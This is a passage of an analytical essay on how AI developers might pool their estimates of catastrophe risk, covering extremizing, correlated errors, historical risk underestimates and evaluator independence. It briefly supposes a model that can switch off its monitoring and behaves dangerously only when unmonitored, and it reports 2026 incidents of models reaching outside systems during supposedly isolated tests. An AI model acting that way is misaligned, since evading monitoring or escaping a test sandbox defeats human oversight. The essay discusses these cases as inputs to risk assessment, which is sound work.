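| 50% | 1.67 | 4.6% |
| 0% | 5 | 99.1% |

The bottom row follows from Bayes' rule, even though it looks absurd. E's estimate of 10% implies that its evidence multiplied the odds by 111. D's evidence multiplied them by 20, C's by 10 and B's by 5. If the four sets of evidence are independent, the odds should be multiplied by all four factors, which brings them to about 115 to 1. The group should stop unless the developers share more than about 82% of their evidence.

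All of this assumes that the estimates differ because the developers have different evidence. If E started from 5%, the evidence behind its 10% only roughly doubled the odds, and the rest of its pessimism was there from the start. An organiser who uses 0.1% as E's starting point treats that initial pessimism as evidence and then amplifies it.

### A factor for groups whose overlap is unknown

Organisers rarely know *λ*. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore look for a factor that performs reasonably well whatever the overlap. They compare each method with somebody who knows all the experts' evidence, and ask what share of that person's improvement over the prior the method is guaranteed to achieve, measured by squared error. For *n* experts, their factor is

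*d* = *n*(√(3*n*² − 3*n* + 1) − 2)/(*n*² − *n* − 1).

| Experts | Factor | Guarantee for one expert picked at random | Guarantee for the plain average | Guarantee for the extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 1.42 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |

The extremizing factor approaches 1.73 as the group grows. It stays this low because it has to be a compromise between 1, the best factor when all the experts have the same evidence, and *n*, the number of experts, which is the best factor in one of the paper's examples with independent evidence.

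The theorem covers arithmetic means of estimated quantities, including probabilities, because a probability is the expected value of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the five developers and a prior of 0.1%, the factor raises the arithmetic mean from 2.72% to 4.1%. Measured from 50% instead of the prior, the same factor gives −22%, which is not a valid probability. Applying the factor to log odds avoids impossible results, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that use.

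The guarantee also requires that the organiser know the prior and that the experts' evidence satisfy a condition called "projective substitutes", which roughly means that each new piece of evidence helps people less if they already have other pieces. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example where this condition fails. Two experts each see a random bit, 0 or 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each expert can only say 50%, and no formula for combining their estimates can improve on that, even though the two bits together determine whether the event happens.

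Evidence about AI could easily combine in this way. Suppose Developer D has found a method that lets a certain kind of model switch off its monitoring, and Developer E has found that such models behave dangerously only when unmonitored. Either finding alone might barely change a risk estimate, but together they would be alarming. Extremizing the two nearly unchanged estimates would not reveal the danger, but an assessor who had read both findings could recognize it.

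### What the forecasting tournaments found

The strongest evidence for extremizing comes from geopolitical forecasting. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, asked more than 2,000 people to forecast events such as foreign elections over a year. Of the changes they made to the plain average, extremizing it, or pushing it away from 50%, helped most. They used a strength of 3 to 4, where 1 leaves the average unchanged. Averaging first and then transforming worked better than the reverse. But they warned that this strength may not suit other problems, and that if all the forecasters give the same figure, there may be no reason to transform it.

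The reference point matters in practice too. On 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds had a logarithmic loss of 0.370. Extremizing from even odds by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor reduced the loss to 0.351. Extremizing from 36%, the share of the events that happened, reduced it to 0.340, but an organiser would not have known that share in advance.

When forecasters exchange evidence, their average forecast needs less extremizing. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a project in which some participants worked alone and others worked in teams, sharing news articles and explaining their reasoning. After the first year, the organisers put the 60 best performers, known as superforecasters, into five teams of 12. According to Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, the average forecast of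 such a team often needs little or no extremizing, because each member's forecast already reflects most of what the team knows. They also report that forecasters who rated their own expertise more highly seemed to need less extremizing.

In its creators' own test, on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, the method had an average squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the arithmetic mean. Only 23 of the events happened, so pushing a low forecast further down usually reduced the error.

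### When to move the other way

Shared evidence can make an average too extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which two experts estimate the chance that a borrower defaults. They start with no idea of the default rate, and each sees the outcomes of two earlier loans, one of which they both see. One expert sees two defaults and estimates 75%, while the other sees one default and one repayment and estimates 50%. Their average is 62.5%, but the three loans together include two defaults and one repayment, which would give an estimate of 60%.

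An organiser who knows this set-up can infer that the shared loan defaulted, because one expert saw only defaults, and that the repayment was therefore the other expert's private loan. Between them the experts have seen three loans, two of which defaulted, which supports an estimate of 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice. If all four loans had been different, three of the four would have defaulted. That would have supported 67%, and the organiser would have been right to extremize.

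Lichtendahl and colleagues combined three statistical models' predictions of mortgage defaults and of faulty used cars, which had base rates of 8.5% and 12.3%. The best version of their method made the average more extreme in about 80% of cases and less extreme in the rest.

When AI developers share most of their evidence, extremizing from the wrong reference point can move the combined estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose five developers start at 0.1%, and a public incident then multiplies the odds by ten, raising the risk to about 1%. Each developer runs a private test that independently halves the odds, so all five report 0.5%. Someone with all the evidence would halve the odds five times, to a risk of 0.03%. An organiser who extremized from 0.1% with a factor of 1.5 would raise the estimate to 1.1%. The right reference point is the 1% supported by the shared evidence, because averaging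 the reports understates only the evidence from the private tests. If the tests all have the same blind spot, however, 0.03% is far too low.

### What developers share and what they keep private

Nobody has measured how much evidence the leading developers have in common, but the main kinds are easy to list.

| Evidence | Who has it | Relevance to another developer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers on how models misbehave and safeguards fail | Everyone | Already part of every estimate |
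| Public evaluations of released models | Everyone | Already part of every estimate |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Everyone, for public reports; one company, for private ones | High if the evaluator ran the same tests on several models |
| Knowledge that staff bring from a former employer | Two or more companies | Methods and opinions carry over better than old test results |
| Tests of an unreleased model | Its developer, and sometimes an evaluator | Low, unless both companies use the training method that caused the result |
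| Records of attempted misuse | The company whose product people tried to misuse | Fairly high, because the same people could switch to another model |
| Unpublished incidents and near misses | The company where they happened | High if the cause is common to the industry, otherwise low |

AI developers share much of their evidence. They build similar systems from similar published research, and they hire from one another (several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI). METR has examined internal models at four developers, so some of the outside checks also come from the same evaluator.

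The developers also have a lot of private evidence, but much of it concerns models other than the one under consideration. Suppose Developer A wants to publish its model's weights. Developer E may have alarming test results about its own unreleased model, but these matter for A's model only if it is likely to share the cause. The four rivals could therefore share nearly all their evidence relevant to A's release, even though each company keeps many secrets. If they still disagree, they probably interpret the same evidence differently or started from different priors. Averaging is a reasonable way to handle such disagreement, while extremizing would treat it as extra evidence.

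Developer A has separate evidence from its own tests, but it also has an interest in a low estimate, so an organiser should hesitate to amplify its optimism. Records of misuse are the evidence most likely to be both separate and relevant. If B has seen criminals try to use its model for one kind of attack and C has seen a different group try another, both findings may apply to A's model, and averaging the estimates would understate the findings' combined weight.

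### When extremizing makes sense for developers

Extremizing requires a reference point that the developers accept, private evidence that bears on the step itself, and a way to tell whether the developers' evidence overlaps. An organiser could meet these conditions by asking each developer for two estimates, one based only on the evidence in the assessor's summary and one that also includes its private evidence. The difference between the two, in log odds, is the weight the developer gives its private evidence. Once the assessor has removed any duplicates, the organiser can average the first estimates and add the private differences to that average.

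Suppose C and D each have a private finding that doubles the odds, raising C's estimate from 0.5% to 1% and D's from 1% to 2%. The other three have no relevant private evidence. The geometric mean of odds rises only from 0.77% on the shared evidence to 1.02% on the final estimates, because averaging across five developers gives each doubling a fifth of its weight. The odds should double twice if the findings are separate, which gives 3.1%, but only once if both come from the same incident, which gives 1.54%, just over the threshold. The arithmetic mean of the estimates on the shared evidence is already 2.42%, so the group should stop even without the private findings.

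This method amplifies only the private evidence and averages the developers' differing views of the shared evidence. It still relies on developers to judge the strength of their own findings, so the assessor should check any large adjustment, especially one that lowers the risk estimate and comes from the developer that wants to take the irreversible step.

The organiser can often avoid the problem. If the assessor's summary can cover the private findings, each developer can take them into account in its second estimate. The developers are then in much the same position as a team of superforecasters, and the extremizing factor should be 1.

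A factor of 1 is also the right default when the organiser can't establish a reference point or how much evidence the developers share. The group should not approve an irreversible step because extremizing from 50% lowered the pooled risk. If five developers had learned nothing and each reported a prior of 1%, a factor of 1.5 measured from 50% would still cut the pooled risk to 0.10%.

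## How far shared errors limit the gain from pooling

Developers who share most of their evidence are likely to share mistakes too, and averaging their estimates cannot remove a mistake they all made. The gain from pooling therefore depends on how strongly the developers' errors are correlated.

### A model of the errors

Write Developer *i*'s estimate, in log odds, as

*x*ᵢ = *t* + *b* + *e*ᵢ,

where *t* is the true log odds, *b* is the shared bias and *e*ᵢ is the developer's remaining error. The remaining errors average zero over many questions and have a standard deviation of σ. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far they move together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they are identical. Each error then has a common part, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ².

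A shared bias pushes all the developers' estimates in the same direction on every question, and they will probably have one if they all profit from low estimates. A common error also affects all the developers, but it changes from one question to the next. For example, if they all use the same unreliable test, it may make one model look too safe and the next too dangerous. Averaging the estimates removes neither kind of error, and nobody can tell the two apart in a single decision.

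The average of *n* errors has a variance made up of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by *n*²:

(*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²)/*n*² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

Adding developers to the group reduces only the part of the error that they don't share. If five developers' errors have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average estimate is 68% of a single developer's, so its typical error is only about 18% smaller. If the errors were independent, it would be 55% smaller.

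The average of *m* independent experts has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 5 developers are worth | 20 developers are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
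| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied limits on the gain from pooling estimates with correlated, normally distributed errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and found that these limits "tend to be remarkably low". If the correlation between any two developers' errors were 0.6, a thousand developers would still be worth fewer than two independent experts.

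### What each rule does to shared optimism

Suppose five developers have σ = 1.5, ρ = 0.6 and a shared bias of −1, so their estimated odds of catastrophe are about 37% of the true odds. The true risk is 3%, and the group approves the step if the figure it uses is below 1.5%. These developers would usually disagree less than developers A to E do.

| Figure the group uses | Expected error in log odds | Risk estimate with that error | Chance of wrongly approving the step |
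|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | −2.1 | 0.4% | 85% |
| One developer picked at random | −1.0 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Mean of the log odds | −1.0 | 1.1% | 59% |
| Arithmetic mean | −0.7 | 1.6% | about 50% |
| Highest estimate | +0.1 | 3.3% | 27% |

The lowest of five independent normal errors is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. Here only the private errors differ between developers, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so the most optimistic developer's estimate is on average 1.1 below the group's mean. Adding the shared bias brings its average error to −2.1. The highest estimate is on average 1.1 above the mean, which happens to cancel the bias almost exactly. With a larger bias or a higher correlation, even the most pessimistic developer would tend to be too optimistic.

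Letting the most optimistic developer decide adds an error of 1.1, about half of the total. Averaging the log odds removes this error but not the bias the developers share. The median has the same expected error as that average. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities removes about two thirds of the total error, because random errors push it upwards whether or not the developers are biased.

Averaging the log odds gives the group almost the same chance of a wrong approval as picking one developer at random. Averaging reduces the scatter around a figure that is below the threshold, but some of that scatter would have moved the group towards the right answer. If the errors were independent and the bias stayed at −1, the chance of a wrong approval would *rise* to 67%, and with enough developers it would approach certainty. Without the bias, the chance of a wrong approval would be 28% even at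 ρ = 0.6. When developers share a bias, most of the benefit of pooling comes from no longer letting the most optimistic one decide.

### Why correlation also weakens the unilateralist's curse

The more correlated developers' errors are, the closer the lowest estimate tends to be to the average. For five estimates, the expected gap is 1.16σ√(1 − ρ). With σ = 1.5, the gap is 1.74 when the errors are independent, 1.10 when ρ is 0.6 and 0.55 when ρ is 0.9.

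Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as in a sense the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that the majority of a large enough group is almost always right if each member is right more often than not. Both the theorem and their model assume independent errors. *Competitive Bidding with Dependent Value Estimates* relaxes the same assumption for the winner's curse in auctions. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, five agents with independent errors have a 57.8% chance of taking a step whose true value is −1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance falls to about 38%. At a correlation of 1 it is 15.9%, the same as for one agent, because all five make the same judgement.

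*Unilateralist*, a mailing-list message by one of the paper's co-authors (Sandberg, 2012), compares ways of deciding whether to take a step whose true value follows a normal distribution. Each of five agents sees that value plus an independent error of the same typical size, and everyone receives the true value if anybody acts. Sandberg measured the loss compared with somebody who knows the true value. A lone agent lost about half as much as five who each acted on their own estimate. Using the more cautious threshold that Bayes' rule recommends halved the loss again, and a majority vote halved it once more. Averaging the estimates was only slightly better than voting.

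Sandberg gave these as rough figures. The losses below come from an exact calculation for the same five agents, with and without correlated errors, and are measured in standard deviations of the step's value.

| How the five agents decide | Loss with independent errors | Loss with ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who thinks the step is good takes it | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| One agent, chosen beforehand, decides | 0.117 | 0.117 |
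| Each acts only above a cautious threshold | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| Majority vote | 0.047 | 0.094 |
| Average of the estimates | 0.035 | 0.091 |

When errors are independent, averaging removes 81% of the loss from deciding separately. When the correlation between errors is ρ = 0.6, it removes 36%, although the loss is smaller to begin with. Sandberg explained the limit by saying that agents have no more data to process once they have shared their estimates. Agents with correlated errors have less data from the start.

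Voting and averaging differ little in the simulation partly because a bad step loses about as much as a good one gains, so the size of an estimate rarely matters much once the agents know its sign. The size matters more for the developers, whose stakes are far more lopsided. The simulation also leaves out shared bias, which would add to the loss under every method in the table.

### Agreement cannot reveal a shared error

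The bias and the common part of the error are the same in every developer's estimate, so they cancel out when the organiser compares the estimates. The spread reflects only the private part of the error, which has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

Suppose five developers' log odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, which could happen whether their errors are independent or strongly correlated. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.22, and the true odds are probably within a factor of about 1.5 of the pooled odds. If the correlation ρ is 0.9, the same spread implies that each developer's error has a standard deviation σ of 1.58. The average then has a standard deviation of 1.52, and the true odds could be 20 times higher or lower than the pooled odds.

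The standard deviation of 0.78 for the average log odds of Developers A to E assumed independent errors. If the correlation ρ is 0.6, the standard deviation rises to 2.27. An organiser who ignores correlation would therefore greatly overstate the precision of the pooled estimate.

Developers can also agree and be wrong when each lacks a different piece of evidence. Rational people who exchange opinions frankly tend to converge, but the estimate they agree on can be far from the one they would reach by sharing everything they know (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021, *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*). The paper proves that people who nearly agree are also close to that fully informed estimate if each piece of evidence adds less the more they already know, which Neyman and Roughgarden also assume for their extremizing factor. Even the fully informed estimate can be wrong,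 because sharing test results will not reveal a failure that every developer's tests miss.

### What rockets and reactors show about optimism

The model takes the shared bias and the correlation as inputs, but nobody can measure either from AI catastrophes because none has happened. Older technologies with rare, severe accidents give some idea of the bias.

The best-known case is the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. These estimates differ by 6.9 in log odds. A safety officer had found that 121 of almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no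 crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

Estimates for the shuttle's main engines had a similar pattern.

| Who estimated the chance of engine failure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

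With the consultant's estimate set at 1.5%, the geometric mean of the odds from the four estimates is about 1 in 2,100, and their arithmetic mean is about 1 in 220. The consultant had the least reason to defend the engines and gave the highest figure, but was not necessarily right. NASA never lost a shuttle to a main-engine failure in 135 flights, although there would have been a 13% chance of that even if the risk had been 1.5% per flight.

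Even the engineers' figure for the whole shuttle may have been too low. After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, its analysts used everything they had learned to reconstruct the risk of earlier flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett) gives the reconstructed risk of the first flight as 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. Estimates from two consultancies had put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in 1982, and at about 1 in 35 in 1983. These estimates, like the engineers' and managers', were therefore all below the reconstructed figure, by between 1.1 in log odds for the 1983 estimate and 9.1 for the managers'.

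The reconstructed risk of 1 in 12 may itself be somewhat too high. If the risk had been constant at that level, there would have been only a 12% chance of 24 safe flights before the Challenger accident. A different comparison by Benjamin and colleagues is more useful for estimating shared bias. They calculated the risk that a thorough assessment would have estimated just before Challenger's last flight, using only what people then understood, and found that the actual risk was about five times as high. Careful analysts would therefore all have had a bias of about −1.6. They would have known that cold could make the booster seals fail and that foam could damage the orbiter, but would have thought both less likely than they were.

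The same comparison is possible for nuclear power. The Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed assessment of its kind, put the risk of a core melt in the United States at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Benjamin and colleagues counted three such accidents worldwide through the end of 2012 (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000. Because two of the accidents came in the first 4,000 reactor-years, the researchers concluded that the true risk at the time of the study was four to ten times its estimate.

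Three accidents are weak statistical evidence for this, because there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more if the study's figure had applied to every reactor in the world. The causes of the accidents are stronger evidence. The study had not considered the poor control-room instruments that let the accident at Three Mile Island develop, and the operators' mistakes at Chernobyl were outside the scope of the risk analyses of the time. More analysts using the same methods would have left out the same things.

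The bias may be larger for new technology built in a hurry. Benjamin and colleagues used the failure records of early rockets to estimate how far unknown or underrated dangers raised the initial risk above the known risk. They put the initial risk at about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz family, which was developed under extreme time pressure. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas, built under less pressure, and about one for the Delta, which came from a rocket whose early faults engineers had already fixed. Frontier AI seems closer to Soyuz than to Delta. These ratios are cruder than the shuttle's, because most of the programmes never made a formal risk assessment.

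People also study accidents more than they study the absence of accidents, so if an industry greatly overestimated a risk and nothing happened, few people would measure the error. Still, the ratios of three to ten correspond to biases of −1.1 to −2.3 in log odds, so the −1 in the example is a modest bias for developers to plan for. NASA's safety advisers recommended keeping "a healthy margin" between calculated risk and the highest acceptable risk. With a threefold margin, Developers A to E would need a pooled risk below 0.5% to proceed under a 1.5% threshold.

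### How closely errors move together

Panels of human experts give a rough guide to the correlation between errors. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, used questions with known answers and recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was too high or too low. Among eight experts on how radioactive material disperses after an accident, the average correlation was about 0.55, so the panel was worth about 1.6 or 1.7 independent experts. The average was 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting office rents.

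All eight dispersion experts estimated too low on the same eight of the 23 questions. If each expert had been too low just as often but independently of the others, we would expect this on fewer than one question. Each was also too low more often than too high, so the panel had both a shared bias and correlated errors. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels they tested. But panels with more questions tended to fail the independence test, so some of the others may have had too few questions to detect a correlation.

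AI models, which developers might use as assessors, offer far more data on shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

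In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) and Grok 4.5 (xAI) were each right between 91% and 93% of the time on the main test. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a set of safety-related questions, the correlation was 0.60.

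Adding a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised decision model and found that the language models also made nearly all of its confident errors. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, since the human raters who supplied it also disagreed with one another.

These figures suggest that 0.6 is a reasonable correlation to try for AI developers, but they were measured on models, and the people at a company can think differently from its model. The tasks also differ, since the models were choosing between answers and developers estimate the probability of a catastrophe. If each developer used its own model to help with the estimate, the correlation between the models could carry over to the developers' estimates.

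In 2026, several AI developers found that their models had reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to isolate them. Companies that judged their models' safety by assuming such tests were sealed would have been wrong in the same direction. Anthropic reviewed its own tests only after events at OpenAI, so more than one company had lacked a check for the problem. The incidents may still have had unrelated causes, and there are too few of them to calculate a correlation.

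An average correlation can also hide a bloc of developers large enough to decide the result. Suppose three of five developers rely on one flawed test and have identical errors, while the other two have independent errors. The average correlation between pairs is only 0.3, so by the formula the group is equivalent to 2.3 independent experts. But if the three give the same estimate, that estimate is always the median, and they can win every majority vote, so under either rule the group is equivalent to one expert. Hossain and colleagues found a similar effect among AI judges, where concentrating errors in a smaller group could lower the measured correlation while making the majority less reliable.

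### More developers or one outsider

To improve a pooled estimate, an organiser could invite more developers or find an assessor who makes different mistakes. The table below starts with five developers whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. The assessor's errors have the same standard deviation as a developer's, and the organiser averages log odds using the weights that minimise the variance.

| Group | Variance of the pooled estimate | Independent experts it is worth |
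|---|---|---|
| Five developers | 0.68σ² | 1.5 |
| Ten developers | 0.64σ² | 1.6 |
| Any number of developers | above 0.60σ² | below 1.7 |
| Five developers and an independent assessor | 0.40σ² | 2.5 |
| Five developers and an assessor with a correlation of 0.3 with each | 0.55σ² | 1.8 |
| Five developers and an assessor with a correlation of 0.6 with each | 0.67σ² | 1.5 |

The independent assessor gets about 40% of the weight, and each developer gets about 12%. With equal weights for all six, the variance would be 0.50σ², still well below what any number of similar developers could achieve. Even an assessor whose independent errors were more than three times as large as the developers' would reduce the variance as much as five more developers would.

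An assessor without the developers' bias would also reduce the pooled estimate's bias, from −1 to about −0.6 with those weights. If the organiser knew that the developers' bias was −1, they would minimise the total squared error by giving the assessor about 53% of the weight.

Diversity brought a similar benefit among the AI judges, though it did not always make the majority more accurate. Six frontier models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models with published weights raised this to 3.8. A majority of all eleven was right less often than the three models from different companies on the main test (91.5% against 93.3%), but more often on the safety-related questions (71.3% against 68.0%). Independent errors help most when the organiser also accounts for each assessor's accuracy.

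If every developer adjusts its estimate towards the same assessor's, they all take on part of the assessor's error. Suppose five developers start with independent errors, and each then moves halfway to the assessor's estimate in log odds. If the assessor is about as accurate as they are, their errors will have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of their average rises from 0.20σ² to 0.30σ², even though they have all consulted another expert. The organiser should therefore keep the assessor's estimate separate and count it once.

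### How independent an evaluator can be

A financially independent evaluator can still share a company's mistakes. If it relies on the company's logs, it will miss anything missing from them, however honest it is. METR's pilot with four developers combined information from the companies with METR's own evaluations of their models. METR's evaluations are more likely to have independent errors than the information the companies supplied.

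Payment alone does not make an evaluator optimistic. The engineer with the highest risk estimate for the shuttle's engines was a consultant to NASA, while the people at the company that built them were much more confident. But a company that selects its own evaluator can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three evaluators have independent, unbiased errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a developer has a good idea of what each will conclude. If it hires the most optimistic, the evaluator has been selected for optimism just as the developers were, and the expected error is −1.3, which is worse than the developers' own bias in the example.

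Access gives companies a similar influence. METR offered the companies silent exits and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because it needed good relations with them. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Still, the companies had less control than under some of METR's earlier agreements, which required company approval for certain reports. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication and made only minor edits and additions in response.

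Developers could reduce these pressures by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else choose the evaluators, or by picking evaluators at random from a list that all the developers accept. They would also have to promise access in advance, so that no company could shut out an evaluator after a critical report. The evaluator should design some of its own tests and record its estimate before it sees the developers' figures.

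An organiser can check an evaluator's independence by comparing its errors on seed questions with the developers'. But with only 20 questions, an evaluator whose errors are independent of a developer's could easily show a correlation anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, so the organiser should also ask which tests and records the evaluator's estimate depends on.

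## Acting on the most pessimistic estimate

A group that suspects its members share an optimistic bias, and has no independent assessor to correct for it, could ignore the averages and act on the highest estimate it receives. Developers A to E would then put the risk of the step at 10%, Developer E's estimate, and not proceed. This rule follows from a well-developed theory of imprecise probability, which uses a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number.

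### Choosing by the worst expected value

The theory grew partly out of a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, each red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Guessing the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but strongly prefer the urn with the known mix. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn explains this preference. If that probability is below 50%, red's is above 50%, and betting on red from that urn should be the best bet.

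Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggested that people know too little about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value across the set. If the set runs from 30% to 70%, either bet on the unknown urn is worth $30 at worst, compared with $50 for the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms behaves as if following this rule. One axiom is uncertainty aversion, which means that somebody indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. For example, splitting a stake between red and black in the unknown urn guarantees $50.

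With the earlier gain of 1 and loss of 66, taking the step is worth +0.93 at A's estimate of 0.1% and −5.70 at E's estimate of 10%. Refraining is worth 0 whatever the risk, so its worst case is better and the group refrains. With only these two options, the worst-case rule is equivalent to checking whether the highest estimate exceeds the 1.5% threshold.

A third option can change the choice. Suppose the developer could give vetted researchers access to the model instead of publishing its weights. This would bring a gain of 0.4, and everyone agrees it would carry a twentieth of the risk of publishing. Vetted access is then worth +0.40 on A's estimate and +0.07 on E's. Its worst case is better than doing nothing, so the group would choose it.

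Gilboa and Schmeidler described one person who can't settle on a probability, but each of the five developers may be quite sure of its own. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* applies the worst-case rule to groups. Its model assumes that each person has a single probability, and that their disagreement gives society a set of probabilities. Society then applies the rule to that set.

Keeping the developers' views separate can also preserve agreements that averaging destroys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports a theorem that if members of a group differ in both their probabilities and their values, no compromise between them can always respect their unanimous preferences. Suppose Developer F puts the risk at 0.1% and the loss at 500 times the gain, while G puts them at 5% and 10 times. Both think the step is worth taking, with expected values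 of +0.50 and +0.45 times the gain. But averaging their probabilities and their losses gives a 2.55% risk of losing 255 times the gain, an expected value of −5.5. The step passes the worst-case rule if each developer's probability is paired with that developer's own loss estimate.

Developers would find few working precedents for keeping the whole range of estimates. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, found that many established methods reduce uncertainty to single estimates. They left imprecise probability out of their main comparison because it only partly matched the methods that risk managers commonly use.

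### Other rules for the same range

The worst-case rule ignores every estimate except the least favourable. A compromise named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz gives some weight to the worst expected value and the rest to the best. For publishing or doing nothing, publishing wins only if

0.93 − 6.63*w* > 0,

where *w* is the weight on the worst case. The weight therefore has to be below about 14%. Here the compromise is just a weighted arithmetic mean of A's and E's estimates, and it ignores the three developers in between.

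Minimax regret compares how much the group could lose by choosing wrongly. If E is right, publishing is 5.70 worse than refraining. If A is right, refraining is 0.93 worse than publishing. The group refrains because that option has the smaller maximum regret. With two options, this is the same as comparing the midpoint of the range, 5.05%, with the threshold, so the rule is more lenient than the worst-case rule. If E had said 2.5%, the midpoint would be 1.3% and the group would publish, although E's expected value would still be negative. The calculation has to use expected values, because regret over the outcomes themselves would compare a loss of 66 with a missed gain of 1, and the group would refuse every such step however small the risk.

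The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive approach, in which an option is admissible only if it has the highest expected value under at least one permitted probability (Levi 1999, *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*). Publishing passes this test under A's estimate and refraining passes under E's, so the test doesn't decide between them. Levi's full theory then adds conditions that depend on the decision maker's values, and comparing worst cases is one way to choose among the remaining options.

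| Rule | Publish or do nothing | With vetted access as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Best worst case | Do nothing | Vetted access |
| Best best case | Publish | Publish |
| Hurwicz's compromise | Publish if the worst case has less than 14% of the weight | Publish if it has less than 8.5%, otherwise vetted access |
| Minimax regret | Do nothing | Vetted access |
| Levi's admissibility test alone | Either | Publish or vetted access |

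The rules can give different results for safe compromises. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares six options that depend on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 either way. It has the best worst case, but at every probability in the range some other option has a higher expected value, so it fails Levi's test. It passes a weaker test, maximality, which rejects an option only if the same single alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. An organiser working with competing companies may want a measure that none of them considers best but all can accept.

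### The case for the pessimist's figure

Lopsided losses are the most obvious reason for caution, but they support the worst-case rule less than they seem to, because the action threshold already includes the loss of 66. *Knightian uncertainty*, a post on LessWrong, makes this objection with a thousand-sided die. You can have $100 for certain, or $101 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having to pay $898 instead. The gamble pays a tenth of a cent more on average, yet a sensible person can still refuse it because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollar helps. A realistic measure of the harm is enough to justify refusing. Developers who think that 66 understates the loss from a catastrophe should likewise raise *L*, which lowers the threshold for every pooling rule.

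The option value of waiting is a better argument. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea that became known as quasi-option value, the value of what a decision maker could learn by delaying an irreversible step. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, it arises only when the step is irreversible, its effects are uncertain, and there is an opportunity to learn more.

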